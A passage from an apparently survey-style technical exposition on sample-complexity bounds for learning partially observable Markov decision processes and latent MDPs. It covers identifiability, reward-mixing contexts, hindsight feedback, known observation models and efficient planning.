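When hidden states look alike, even unlimited data may not determine the transitions. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) construct two POMDPs with different transitions that produce the same distribution over observations under every sequence of actions. They study systems such as locking mechanisms, where a robot may want to pursue a new goal after it has learned the dynamics. A predictive state representation (PSR) has no hidden states, so the robot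 can't use one directly to plan for a reward defined on a hidden state.

Shaw and colleagues show that the operators of a predictive state representation (PSR) equal the products of the POMDP's transition and observation matrices, written in an unknown basis. Under rank conditions on these products, a tensor decomposition finds the basis. If some states have the same observation probabilities under every action whose transition matrix has full rank, the method groups them and recovers only the transitions between groups. The researchers construct two POMDPs to prove that no method can do better from such data.

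### When the data determine the kernel

In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions, a model that explains the data well does have nearly the right transitions and emissions. Take any candidate whose log-likelihood on a run of n steps is within G of the true model's. The total error in its emission matrix, and in the transition matrix for each action, is then at most of order

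√((G + d · log(On))/n),

where d is the number of free parameters. With the running example's numbers and one kernel for all steps, d is 859. It does not matter how the learner found the candidate, so the result applies to exact maximum likelihood and to any approximate method that comes close enough. The constant in front is a polynomial in several properties of the system, and it can be large.

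When there are at most as many states as observations, the theorem requires that

- the emission matrix has a smallest singular value above zero, as in the weakly revealing condition;
- the transition matrix of every action has full rank;
- the policy that collects the data looks only at the current observation and takes every action with at least some fixed probability;
- under this policy, the system keeps visiting every hidden state and eventually forgets where it started.

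Together, these conditions ensure that the learner's beliefs vary in every direction before each action. If the beliefs do not vary this way, the data contain too few different mixtures of states to determine how each state behaves. In the two-step example, the belief before the first reading is always half and half, so the single transition always starts from the same mixture.

As with the spectral methods of 2016, the full-rank condition excludes the crying baby problem and any problem where an action replaces a machine with a new one. Zhang and colleagues show that a weaker condition on all the actions together can be used instead.

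The result does not yet close the gap in the transfer example. UMT-PSR uses policies that depend on the whole history and change from round to round, while the recovery theorem assumes a fixed policy without memory. The theorem also assumes one kernel for all steps, while the kernels in the episodic bounds may change with the step. If one machine's kernel is the same at every step, a learner could get around this by spending some of its time on that machine with a policy that picks random actions. Learning the kernel would then take additional samples, and their number would depend on how often the machine visits its rarest state and how quickly the effect of its past fades.

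Once the learner has an accurate transition kernel, it can search only models with that kernel when it learns the next machine. The recovery theorem holds for any restricted class that contains the true model, so the learner's estimate of the new gauge's emission matrix will also be nearly right.

### Which state is which

Even under these assumptions, the learner recovers the matrices only up to a relabelling of the hidden states. Swapping the names of two states in all the tables changes no prediction, so no data can determine the names.

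For a new machine with an unknown gauge, this does no harm. If the learner's "state 3" corresponds to a worn bearing, the third column of the new emission matrix will describe how the new gauge responds to a worn bearing. The names matter when someone supplies information that refers to them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of warehouse robots that may be healthy, degraded or close to failure. A company could reuse one learned model to maximize throughput, save energy or protect the equipment. But to penalize operating a robot that is close to failure, it has to know which of the three recovered states means "close to failure".

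An approximate description, such as that robots close to failure tend to overheat, is enough to match the states. If the learner observes the rewards along with the other data, it doesn't need a description, because it recovers the table of rewards with the same labels as the other matrices.

State names also matter when a learner combines models it has estimated separately. If it learns ten machines one by one, each estimate orders the states arbitrarily, and the kernels can't be meaningfully averaged until the orders agree. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016), by Azizzadenesheli's group, deals with the same problem within a single POMDP. Its algorithm runs a separate decomposition for each action, and each returns the states in a different order. The emission matrix is the same for all actions, so the algorithm matches the columns of its different estimates,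 which works once the estimation errors are small enough. For machines with different gauges, the learner would have to match the kernels instead. UMT-PSR avoids the problem because each list in its set has a single kernel, and therefore a single order of the states.

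## Does sharing transitions help when the agent does not know which task it faces?

In the last section the learner knew which machine it was working on, and a shared kernel reduced its sample bound by at most a factor of 1 + SA/O. Now suppose the operator can see the machine's condition but doesn't know which of several raw materials each run uses. The material stays the same for the whole run and may affect how the machine wears, how often a batch passes inspection, or both.

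In a *latent MDP*, a random draw at the start of each episode picks one of M ordinary MDPs with the same S states and A actions. (In this section, M is the number of contexts.) The agent sees the states and rewards but is never told which MDP, or *context*, it is in. The goal is to maximize the average reward over the draw. The best policy needs memory, because past rewards and transitions are evidence about the context.

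A latent MDP, viewed as a POMDP, has M·S hidden states, one for each pair of state and context. It may not satisfy the revealing condition, for example when the contexts differ only in a distant part of the system. The condition can even fail for every window length. If a scrapped machine stays scrapped and behaves the same in both contexts, the revealing constant α is zero however long the agent watches.

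### A lock made of contexts

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, prove that some latent MDPs require on the order of

(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. The hard instance is a combination lock with M steps. For M = 3, there are three states in a row and a sink that the agent cannot leave. Each step has one right action, and an MDP that does not move on falls into the sink.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
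|---|---|---|---|
| MDP 1 | moves on after the right action | moves on after the right action | reward for the right action |
| MDP 2 | always moves on | moves on after a wrong action | no reward |
| MDP 3 | moves on after a wrong action | moves on after the right action | no reward |

Whatever the agent does, it falls into the sink in exactly one of the three MDPs at step 1, and in exactly one of the remaining two at step 2. It therefore reaches step 3 in a third of all episodes, regardless of its actions. But the remaining MDP is MDP 1 only if both earlier actions were right. All wrong sequences look the same to the learner, so it has to try most of the A³ possible sequences.

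The same construction works for any M and gives A^M sequences. Replacing each state in the row with a tree of about S/M states raises the number of choices per step from A to about SA/M. The factor 1/ε² comes from making the final reward noisy, as in the earlier lock. For the running example with ε = 0.1, the bound is of order 40,000 episodes for two contexts and 3 million for five. The paper's abstract gives the bound as (SA)^M, which for four contexts is 256 times larger than the bound in the theorem.

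For latent MDPs in which every context is deterministic, Kwon and colleagues show that H(SA)^M episodes suffice, up to a polynomial in M. The exponent is the number of contexts, M, whereas in the general POMDP lock it was the horizon. If the same history and action lead to different outcomes in different contexts, seeing one outcome rules out at least one context. This can happen at most M − 1 times in an episode of any length.

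### Identifying two contexts from correlated rewards

In the hard instance, the contexts differ in their transitions. *Reward-mixing MDPs* are latent MDPs in which all contexts share the transition kernel and the starting distribution, and differ only in their rewards. In the factory, this would mean that the raw material affects inspections but not wear. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) solved the case of two equally likely contexts with rewards of 0 or 1.

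The learner sees the states, so it can estimate the shared kernel by counting transitions. It can also estimate the average reward of each state-action pair, but these averages are not enough to choose a good policy. Suppose two pairs each give a reward half of the time on average. Both may give it with probability 0.9 in context 1 and 0.1 in context 2, or one of them may have these probabilities reversed. A reward at one pair is a reason to visit the other in the first case and to avoid it in the second.

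The correlation tells these cases apart. For a state-action pair x, let p₊(x) be the average of its reward probabilities in the two contexts, and p₋(x) half their difference. Context 1 then pays with probability p₊ + p₋ and context 2 with p₊ − p₋. For two pairs x and y that the agent visits in the same episode,

P(both pay) − p₊(x) · p₊(y) = p₋(x) · p₋(y).

In the example, both pairs give a reward in the same episode 41 percent of the time if they are good together and 9 percent of the time if they are not. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.16 in the first case and −0.16 in the second.

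Products for three pairs determine the individual differences. Suppose the products are 0.08 for x and y, −0.04 for x and z, and −0.02 for y and z. Then p₋(x)² = 0.08 × (−0.04)/(−0.02) = 0.16, so p₋(x) is 0.4 or −0.4. If it is 0.4, then p₋(y) = 0.2 and p₋(z) = −0.1. The other choice reverses all three signs, which only swaps the names of the two contexts. For the whole system, the algorithm takes logarithms to turn the products into sums, solves a linear program for the sizes of the differences, and finds signs that fit.

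But some state-action pairs may never occur in the same episode, so the learner cannot measure their correlation. If x and y can occur together but neither can occur with any third pair, a product of 0.16 could come from differences of 0.4 and 0.4 or of 0.32 and 0.5, and the learner cannot tell which, however much data it collects. This does not affect the value of any policy, because the two averages and the correlation determine the joint distribution of the two rewards. The proof extends this argument to correlations that the learner can measure only poorly because few episodes contain both pairs.

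To collect the data, the algorithm includes the pairs it has picked so far in the episode as part of the state. It then explores this larger MDP until no policy is likely to encounter a poorly measured correlation. There are (SA)² correlations, or 1,600 in the running example, and the number of episodes is of order S²A² times a polynomial in H and 1/ε. Kwon and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order S²A²/ε².

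A small example shows where the square comes from. Suppose every action gives a reward of 1 half of the time, except one special action at step 1 and one at step 2, which each give it with probability 0.6 in context 1 and 0.4 in context 2. Averaged over contexts, each special action also gives a reward half of the time, but both give one in the same episode with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. An agent that knows the special actions takes the first, and takes the second only if the first gave a reward, which gets it 0.01 more reward per episode on average. A learner has to test the A² combinations of actions, and each test takes on the order of 1/0.01² episodes.

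### More than two contexts

The 2021 upper bound grows like 1/ε⁴ when the contexts differ only slightly, because the proof relies partly on recovering the reward probabilities. A half-difference of 0.01 in these probabilities at two state-action pairs produces a correlation of 0.0001, which takes about 100 million episodes to detect. A correlation that small hardly affects the value of any policy, so the learner should not have to detect it.

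Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, avoid recovering the probabilities and cover any number of contexts. Their algorithm estimates *moments*, which are the probabilities that several state-action pairs in one episode all give certain rewards. It then finds any model with nearly the same moments and plays that model's best policy. They prove that if the moments of up to

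d = min(2M − 1, H)

pairs match, the two models predict nearly the same trajectories for every policy, including those with memory. There are about (SA)^d such moments, and the number of episodes that suffices is

(SA)^d / ε²,

multiplied by the d-th power of a polynomial in d, H and the number of possible rewards.

The number 2M − 1 comes from an argument that Chen and Moitra developed for mixtures of distributions. The true model and the candidate have 2M contexts between them, and each informative reward removes at least one. For example, with M = 2, the first reward might have probability 0.3 or 0.6 in the true contexts and 0.4 or 0.5 in the candidate's. The 0.3 common to all four probabilities gives no evidence about the context. Subtracting it leaves 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so one context drops out. In the longest case, 2M − 2 rewards leave one context in each model, and one more reward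 is needed to compare them.

For two contexts, this means moments of three pairs. If the contexts are equally likely, moments of two pairs are enough, because the deviations from the average are p₋ in one context and −p₋ in the other, so products of three deviations cancel. The bound is then S²A²/ε² times a polynomial in H and the number of possible rewards, which matches the lower bound's dependence on S, A and ε.

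However, the polynomial in H is large. The proof's choice of constants contributes a factor of (4H²Z)^(2d), where Z is the number of possible rewards. With H = 20, two rewards and d = 3, this factor is about 10^21, so acting at random has a better guarantee for the running example.

The lower bound for general M extends the example with two special actions. With four contexts, three special actions can hide from any test of two. Let each pay with probability 0.6 or 0.4, in the patterns (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Any two of the rewards then look like independent coin flips, but all three pay with probability 0.126 instead of 0.125. Hiding d actions this way takes 2^(d−1) contexts. Chen and Moitra found a construction that needs only about d² contexts, and Kwon and colleagues use it to prove a lower bound of

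(SA)^(c√M) / ε²

for some constant c. It holds only for ε below about M^(−C√M), where C is another constant, so it says little about moderate accuracy.

### When the transitions differ too

Moment matching does not extend to general latent MDPs, where each context has its own transition kernel. The learner cannot estimate these kernels in advance because the context is hidden. Reaching a state also gives evidence about the context, so two policies that reach the same state may do so with different mixtures of contexts, and the learner knows neither mixture.

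Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, gave the first algorithm that needs no further assumptions and whose number of episodes is not exponential in the horizon. They start from *off-policy evaluation*, predicting the results of one policy from data collected by another. In an ordinary MDP this works if the data cover every state-action pair the new policy is likely to visit. As in OMLE, the learner keeps all models that fit the data, but it explores by looking for a policy for which two of them make different predictions. Any such policy must visit some state-action pair, at some step, at least twice as often as every earlier policy. A probability can double only a limited number of times before it reaches 1, so the search ends after about HSA rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

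In a latent MDP, the data have to cover every sequence of up to 2M − 1 state-action pairs that a policy may visit in one episode, in every context. Kwon and colleagues give a counterexample showing that covering single pairs is not enough. The algorithm collects such data by splicing policies together. It picks up to 2M − 1 checkpoints, follows a different earlier policy between consecutive checkpoints, and sometimes takes a random action at a checkpoint. Each new policy at least doubles the chance of getting from one state to another in some context. The counting argument holds even though the learner never finds out which context it is.

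Trying all these splices is what puts M in the exponent. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes that suffices is

(M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2M−1) · M⁴H² · log N / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate models and log N is of order S²A times the number of possible rewards. For the running example with two contexts this exceeds 10^60, and acting at random has a better guarantee until episodes are more than a hundred steps long. The theorem shows that the exponent can depend on M alone, as the 2021 paper had conjectured. It does not bound regret, and whether regret of order √T is possible with a factor of the form (SA)^O(M) remains open.

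Long episodes can remove the exponential dependence on M if the contexts are easy to tell apart. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the transitions of any two contexts differ by a total variation distance of at least δ at every state-action pair. It proves that learning from polynomially many episodes requires a horizon of order log(M/ε)/δ², and that a slightly longer one is enough. At about that length, the history identifies the context with an error probability of at most ε. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and two contexts, the formula gives about 12 steps, ignoring constants. Sharing transitions works against this kind of learning because only the rewards can then distinguish the contexts.

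### Does sharing lower the exponent or only the base?

The table compares the bounds, leaving out 1/ε², logarithms, and factors that depend only on M, H and the number of possible rewards.

| Contexts | Episodes that suffice | Episodes every algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions may differ | (S⁶A⁴)^(2M−1) · S²A | (SA)^M |
| Shared transitions | (SA)^(2M−1) | (SA)^(c√M), for very small ε |
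| Shared transitions, two equally likely contexts | (SA)² | (SA)² |
| Shared transitions, context determines each reward | (SA)^(2 log M) | |

For general rewards, sharing transitions has so far lowered the base of the upper bound from S⁶A⁴ to SA, or from 256 million to 40 in the running example, but the exponent is still 2M − 1. Part of the drop in the base probably reflects a loose analysis of the general case. With two contexts, the exponent cannot be below 2 even if the transitions are shared, and the lower bound without sharing also has exponent 2. For many contexts, the lower bound on the exponent is of order √M with sharing and M without, so sharing may reduce the exponent, but nobody has proved that it does.

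Sharing transitions provably helps when the context determines every reward. The last row of the table comes from a theorem in the 2022 paper, which gives an exponent of 2P log M when reward probabilities are multiples of 1/P. Rewards without noise are the case P = 1, so the exponent for 16 contexts is at most 8. The lock made of contexts also has noiseless rewards in its simplest form, but its transitions are not shared, and it forces an exponent of 16. That lock works only because each action sends one context into the sink, where the agent can learn nothing more about it. This cannot happen with shared transitions, because any sequence of actions then takes every context through the same states with the same probabilities.

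## What other prior knowledge or extra feedback lowers the sample count?

A learner that knows the transition kernel still has to learn the emission matrix. The opposite case, where the emission matrix is known but the transition kernel is not, is also common in practice. For example, an engineer can calibrate a gauge on machines in known condition before anyone knows how a new type of machine wears.

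### A known emission matrix

Knowing the emission matrix lowers the number of unknowns per step from S²A + SO to S²A. In the running example, the total number of unknowns falls from 18,000 to 8,000, and the upper bound falls from about 7 × 10^11 episodes to 3 × 10^11. The reduction is a factor of 1 + O/(SA), so it is largest for sensors with many possible readings. With 500 readings instead of 50, the factor would be 13.5.

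Knowing how noisy the observations are doesn't remove the factor 1/α², because the observations are still just as noisy. The learner also still needs revealing observations. In the blank combination lock, even a learner that knows both states look the same until the last step has to guess the combination.

However, a learner who knows the emission matrix can sometimes identify the right kernel when the observations alone are not enough. In the earlier example of a machine with two conditions, two models with different kernels and different gauges both predict that successive readings agree 51.6 percent of the time. If the learner knows that the gauge is right 60 percent of the time, this agreement rate implies a 10 percent chance that the condition changes between readings, which rules out the other model. But an error of 0.001 in the agreement rate shifts the estimated chance of a change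 by 0.025, or 25 times as much.

Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2024), in *Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Known Observation Model in Average-Reward Setting*, apply the same idea to a system that runs without resets. Their estimator counts how often each pair of consecutive actions and observations occurs. It then uses the known emission matrices to convert these counts into frequencies of pairs of hidden states, which give the transition probabilities after rescaling. The states keep the names they have in the emission matrix, so the relabelling problem does not arise. After n steps, the error in the transition matrices is at most of order

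√(SA/n) / (α² · d · ι),

times a factor that grows if the system is slow to forget its past. Here d is the long-run frequency of the rarest hidden state and ι is the smallest probability with which the policy takes any action.

The number of observations does not appear in the bound. The error is proportional to 1/α², where the square comes from converting two noisy readings at once. For the gauge that is right 60 percent of the time, 1/α² is the factor of 25 from the example. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy therefore grows like 1/α⁴, which is worse than the 1/α² in the bound for optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE).

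Russo and colleagues also assume that every transition has positive probability under every action. This assumption excludes the crying baby problem and every lock with an inescapable bad state. As with the spectral methods, it also removes most of the exploration problem.

Their learning algorithm works in phases that double in length, and in each phase it plays the best policy for the most favourable model that fits the data from the previous phase. Its regret over T steps is of order √(T log T), but only against the best policy that takes every action with probability at least ι. If ι is 0.05, that policy must feed the baby at least once every twenty hours on average, even when the baby is almost certainly sated. The best unrestricted policy can therefore get more reward at every step, and regret against it may grow in proportion to T.

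In simulations with three states, three actions and three observations, the algorithm had lower regret than two earlier ones whose regret bounds are of order T^(2/3). All three algorithms had access to the emission matrices.

Russo and colleagues left open whether regret of order √T is possible against the best unrestricted policy. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) proves that it is. Its algorithm estimates the transition matrix of each action separately and can combine data from different policies, which the 2024 method could not do. The proof also uses a tighter bound on how errors in the model affect the belief. The paper leaves the same guarantee for an unknown emission matrix to future work.

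### Deterministic transitions

When the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, the learner can find the states one step at a time. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues keeps a list of the states reachable at each step, with one action sequence that leads to each. To find the states at the next step, it extends every sequence by every action, plays each extended sequence many times, and records how often each reading comes up at the end. If the frequencies are close to those of a state already on the new list, it treats the two as the same state; otherwise, it adds a new one. Each list has at most S entries, so the algorithm tests at most HSA extended sequences.

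With total reward at most 1, the number of episodes that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors,

HSA · max(O/ε², 1/ξ²),

where ξ is the smallest Euclidean distance between the observation probabilities of two states. It is at least √2 times the smallest singular value of the emission matrix, and it can be positive even when there are more states than observations. For the running example with ξ = 0.2, the formula gives 4 million episodes.

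In the general case, an action may make a good state more likely by only about ε, and detecting this through a noisy sensor takes about 1/(α²ε²) episodes. With deterministic transitions, an action leads to a given state either always or never, so the learner only has to tell states apart, which takes about 1/ξ² episodes per sequence. The accuracy ε matters only for estimating each state's rewards. The learner can use the same episodes for both tasks, so it needs the larger of the two episode counts instead of their product.

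The factor O comes from estimating every state's full observation distribution, which seems to be more than the task requires. The agent always knows which state it is in, so the best policy is a fixed sequence of actions, and finding it requires only knowing the average reward in each state. About 1/ε² episodes per sequence are enough to estimate those averages. The total for the running example would then be 80,000, the same as the fully observable benchmark.

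### Hidden states shown after the episode

Sometimes the learner finds out the hidden state later. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that acts on observations alone but sees the full sequence of hidden states after each training episode. One of its examples is a data centre that has to assign jobs to servers without knowing how long each job will run, and finds out when the job ends. In another, a robot trains in a simulator that records the exact positions of all objects, but has only a camera after training.

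With this feedback, the learner sees after a failed episode at which step the combination lock entered the bad state. In the running example, the learner therefore needs at most 57 failures, the same bound as if it could see the state throughout each episode.

For POMDPs in general, the learner can count transitions and observations directly. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, HOP-B (hindsight optimism with bonus), estimates the transition and observation probabilities from these counts and plans in the estimated model, with two bonus rewards for visiting poorly known parts of the system. The first shrinks as the learner tries a state-action pair more often, as in algorithms for ordinary MDPs. The second shrinks with the number of visits to a state, because even a learner that knows the transitions has to visit a state to learn which observations it produces.

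The number of episodes that suffices, with total reward at most 1 and the same probabilities at every step, is

(SOH³ + SAH²)/ε²,

ignoring logarithms. The revealing constant α is gone, as is the condition that the observations reveal anything. For the running example this is about 4 × 10^8 episodes, compared with 3.6 × 10^10 for the ordinary bound if the probabilities are the same at every step. Nearly all of the 4 × 10^8 comes from the first term, which is the cost of learning the emission matrix. The learner cannot skip this, because its final policy has to infer the state from observations. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues find that seeing the states immediately during training, as in a simulator, has little statistical advantage over seeing them afterwards.

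Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order SO/ε², so the dependence on S and O is optimal. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues, for learners with less feedback, grows only with √O. The two results are consistent because Chen and colleagues consider only revealing POMDPs, while Lee and colleagues allow any finite POMDP, including ones whose observations give almost no information about the state.

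Hindsight also helps in latent MDPs. If the learner is told the context after each episode, a latent MDP with M contexts is a POMDP with M·S hidden states that become visible in hindsight. The number of episodes needed is then polynomial in M, whereas without this feedback M appears in the exponent.

### Several readings from each visited state

A player who saves a video game can reload it and look at the same situation again. Similarly, *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations in Hindsight* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that receives k − 1 additional readings from every state it visited, after the episode has ended, but never sees the states. Neither this feedback nor that of Lee and colleagues can simulate the other, because k readings may not identify the state, and a learner that knows the state cannot generate new readings without knowing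 the emission matrix.

Extra readings do not help with the blank lock because they are blank too. Guo and colleagues prove that a lock with two states and two observations still takes on the order of A^(H−1) episodes for every k. They also identify two classes of POMDPs that the extra readings make learnable.

In the first class, *k-MO-revealing* POMDPs (for "multiple observations"), the k readings from one state together satisfy the single-step revealing condition. The baby that may be hungry, sated or teething is an example with k = 2. A single sound cannot distinguish teething from an equal mixture of hungry and sated, but two independent sounds from the same moment can, because both are cries with probability 0.2025 if the baby is teething and (0.64 + 0.01)/2 = 0.325 for the mixture.

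Each additional reading can enlarge the class. With two possible sounds, only the number of cries among the k readings carries information, and it has k + 1 possible values. The condition can therefore hold for at most k + 1 states, so ten states would need at least 9 readings.

Guo and colleagues learn such a POMDP by running OMLE with the k readings at each step treated as one observation. The optimistic policy may use only the first reading at each step, since the others arrive after the episode. Each reading counts as a sample, so an episode uses kH samples. A sufficient number of samples is k · SA(S²A + SO)/(α²ε²) times a polynomial in H.

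The second class, *distinguishable* POMDPs, requires only that the observation distributions of any two states be at least α apart, measured by the sum of absolute differences. For the teething baby, this distance is 0.7. Under ordinary feedback, this kind of condition is enough for efficient learning when transitions are deterministic, but not in general. It is always enough with sufficient extra readings. Guo and colleagues prove that every α-distinguishable POMDP is k-MO-revealing, with a constant of 1/2, once k is at least of order √O · log(SO)/α².

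The proof relies on *distribution testing*, the field that includes uniformity testing. An *identity test* decides whether samples come from a given distribution or from one at least α away, and takes on the order of √O/α² samples. A series of these tests can identify the state that produced k readings. Guo and colleagues write the test results as a matrix that converts k readings into a state, and use it to show that the revealing condition holds. The tests are used only in the proof, since OMLE doesn't know the distributions to test against and so could not run them.

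Their second algorithm, OST (optimism with state testing), does run tests. It uses *closeness tests*, which decide whether two sets of samples come from the same unknown distribution. This is harder than an identity test, and k has to be of order

√O/α² + O^(2/3)/α^(4/3).

For the running example with α = 0.2, the two terms are about 177 and 116, leaving out constants and logarithms. OST compares the readings from each newly visited state with those from earlier visits and groups the visits that match. If all the tests are right, the groups are the hidden states under arbitrary names, and the learner can continue as if it had seen the states in hindsight. The number of samples is a polynomial in H times

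(SO + SAk)/ε².

Leaving out the powers of H, this is about 1.2 million samples in the running example, compared with 640 million for the approach through OMLE.

The sample count contains 1/(α²ε²) again, because each of the roughly SA/ε² visits needs k readings to identify the state. This bound counts readings, so dividing it by k gives the number of episodes, about (SA + SO/k)/ε² apart from powers of H. A poorer sensor therefore requires more reloads but not more episodes.

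### Part of the state shown during the episode

Full hindsight is unrealistic when the agent never sees part of the state. For example, a phone that checks two of its radio channels never learns how busy the others were. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, describe the hidden state as a list of d components. At each step, the agent chooses some, but never all, of the components to observe. It then picks one of those and an action, and its reward depends on both.

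Shi and colleagues prove that an agent that sees fewer than d components at a time cannot always piece together the full state by looking at different components at different steps. Some problems still require on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, as in the noisy lock.

Seeing part of the state may not help the agent. For example, a lock's state could be three bits that the system redraws at every step. The number of ones is even if the agent has taken only the right actions and odd otherwise, and all combinations with the required parity are equally likely. Any two of the bits then look like independent coin flips in both cases, so the agent needs to see all three to know whether it is still on the right path. Looking at a different pair at the next step does not help, because the system has replaced all three bits by then.

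Shi and colleagues identify two subclasses in which partial information is enough. In both, their algorithms have regret of order √T over T episodes, and the bound gets smaller as the agent sees more components at a time.

In one subclass, the agent also receives a noisy reading of the components it did not choose. For example, a phone may be able to guess how busy one channel is from interference on neighbouring channels. These problems are two-step revealing if the choice of components is written as a separate step. Regret in two-step revealing problems can grow like T^(2/3) when the agent has to give up reward to get information, but here the agent gets a noisy reading whatever it chooses.

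The other subclass has no extra readings, but each component changes independently of the others, and the agent can adapt its choice of components only to a limited extent. The three-bit lock violates the independence assumption because any two bits and the parity determine the third.

### Paying to measure the state

An agent may also be able to observe the whole state, though doing so can have drawbacks. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, the agent decides at every step whether to measure the hidden state before it chooses its main action. Measuring does no immediate harm but can affect later states. For example, a health app that often asks its users how they feel learns more about them, but may annoy them into ignoring its advice.

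As described earlier, these problems satisfy the two-step revealing condition with α = 1 when the reward depends only on the visible part of the state. The bound for revealing POMDPs then has a factor of A² for the two-step window, and its 1/α² factor equals 1. The bound holds no matter how harmful measuring is. But if measuring ruins the rest of an episode, regret may grow like T^(2/3), as it does with the revealing action in the lock.

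Measuring can be worthwhile even when the agent knows the model. The paper splits its benefit into an immediate effect, which is never negative, and a delayed effect, which can be. If the parent believes the baby is hungry with probability 0.47, feeding costs 5 points and ignoring the baby costs 5.2 on average, counting only the action and any hunger in the next hour. A parent who checked first would feed only a hungry baby, at an average cost of 2.9. Checking therefore saves about 2 points in the next hour, and is worthwhile unless it disturbs the baby enough to cost more than that later.

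An algorithm for this trade-off was tested in simulations based on 42 participants in HeartSteps, a program that encourages physical activity. When surveys did no harm, always sending them worked best. When they did harm, either never sending them or letting the algorithm decide worked best, depending on the size of the effects.

### The kinds of help side by side

The bounds in the table omit logarithms and assume total reward is at most 1. The first row is the ordinary single-step bound. T counts steps in the third row and episodes in the eighth.

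| Help | Factor removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, revealing observations | | SAH³(S²A + SO)/(α²ε²) episodes |
| Known emission matrix | SO unknowns per step | S³A²H³/(α²ε²) episodes |
| Known emission matrix, one long run | dependence on O | regret of order √T |
| Deterministic transitions | product of 1/α² and 1/ε² | HSA · max(O/ε², 1/ξ²) episodes |
| States shown after each episode | 1/α² and the revealing condition | (SOH³ + SAH²)/ε² episodes, same probabilities at every step |
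| k readings per visited state, distinguishable states | 1/α² from the number of episodes | (SO + SAk)/ε² readings, times a polynomial in H |
| Part of the state shown, no further assumptions | none | at least of order A^(H−1)/ε² episodes |
| Part of the state shown, with noisy readings of the rest or independent components | exponential factor | regret of order √T |
| Action that measures the state | 1/α² | S²A²H³(S²A + SO)/ε² episodes |

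## Do the bounds survive limits on computation or on data collection?

Most of the sample counts so far assume a learner that has unlimited computation and can play any policy. Practical learners have to finish in a reasonable time, and some have only data collected by another policy.

### Why nobody can run OMLE as stated

In every round, OMLE has to check every candidate model against the data. In the running example, computing the likelihood of one episode under one model takes only about 2,000 multiplications. But the list of representative models described earlier has about e^18,000, or 10^7,800, entries, far too many to check. For each model that survives the check, the learner would also have to find the best policy, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

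Golowich and colleagues prove in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a short description. An efficient algorithm therefore needs a condition that guarantees such a policy exists.

### Beliefs forget their distant past

Under γ-observability, where different beliefs produce noticeably different observations, an agent can forget what happened long ago and still act almost optimally. Suppose a babysitter takes over just before one o'clock. The parent, who fed the baby at midnight, believes it is hungry with probability 0.1. The babysitter doesn't know when the baby was fed and starts from 0.5. Both then hear the same sound.

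| Sound at one o'clock | Probability of the sound | Parent's belief in hunger | Babysitter's belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crying | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| quiet | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The gap was 0.40 before the sound. It grows slightly if the baby cries, but on average it falls to 0.20.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, explains why. If b is the correct belief, b′ a wrong one and E the emission matrix, then on average an observation changes the divergence from KL(b, b′) to

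KL(b, b′) − KL(Eb, Eb′).

In the example it falls from 0.37 to 0.19. Transitions never increase the divergence, so every informative observation brings the two beliefs closer. Under γ-observability, the subtracted term is at least γ²‖b − b′‖₁²/2. It becomes tiny once the beliefs are close, so this argument alone gives only a slow, polynomial decline. Golowich and colleagues prove an exponential one. If one agent starts from the correct belief and another from the uniform one, the expected distance between their beliefs after t steps is at most

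(1 − γ⁴)^t · S.

The noisy sensor with ten states has γ = 1/2, and the bound falls below 0.1 after about 70 steps. With γ = 0.2, that takes about 2,900 steps.

The bound holds only on average, because some unlikely histories can keep the beliefs apart for a long time.

An agent can therefore act on the last L actions and observations, starting from a uniform belief L steps ago. There are about (OA)^L such windows. If we treat each one as a state, the POMDP becomes approximately an ordinary MDP, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in its size. Golowich and colleagues obtain a planning time of

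H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for some constant C. This is *quasi-polynomial*, which means that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of n = 1,000, n^(log n) is about 10^21, while 2^n is about 10^301.

### Learning the window model

A learner has to estimate the transition probabilities of the window model. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich and colleagues) presents BaSeCAMP, an algorithm that does this by counting. For every step h, it plays an exploratory policy until about L steps before h, then takes random actions and records which observation follows each window. Each window comes up rarely, so the number of episodes needed grows like a power of (OA)^L.

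The exploratory policies have to reach every hidden state that any policy can reach, although the learner never sees the states. BaSeCAMP looks for a barycentric spanner of the observation distributions that different policies can produce. The spanner is a few of these distributions whose linear combinations, with coefficients between −2 and 2, give all the others. The emission matrix preserves differences between state distributions, so the same combinations also give the distributions over hidden states. In the estimated model, a policy picked at random from the spanner's O policies reaches each state with at least 1/(4O²) of the highest probability any policy can achieve.

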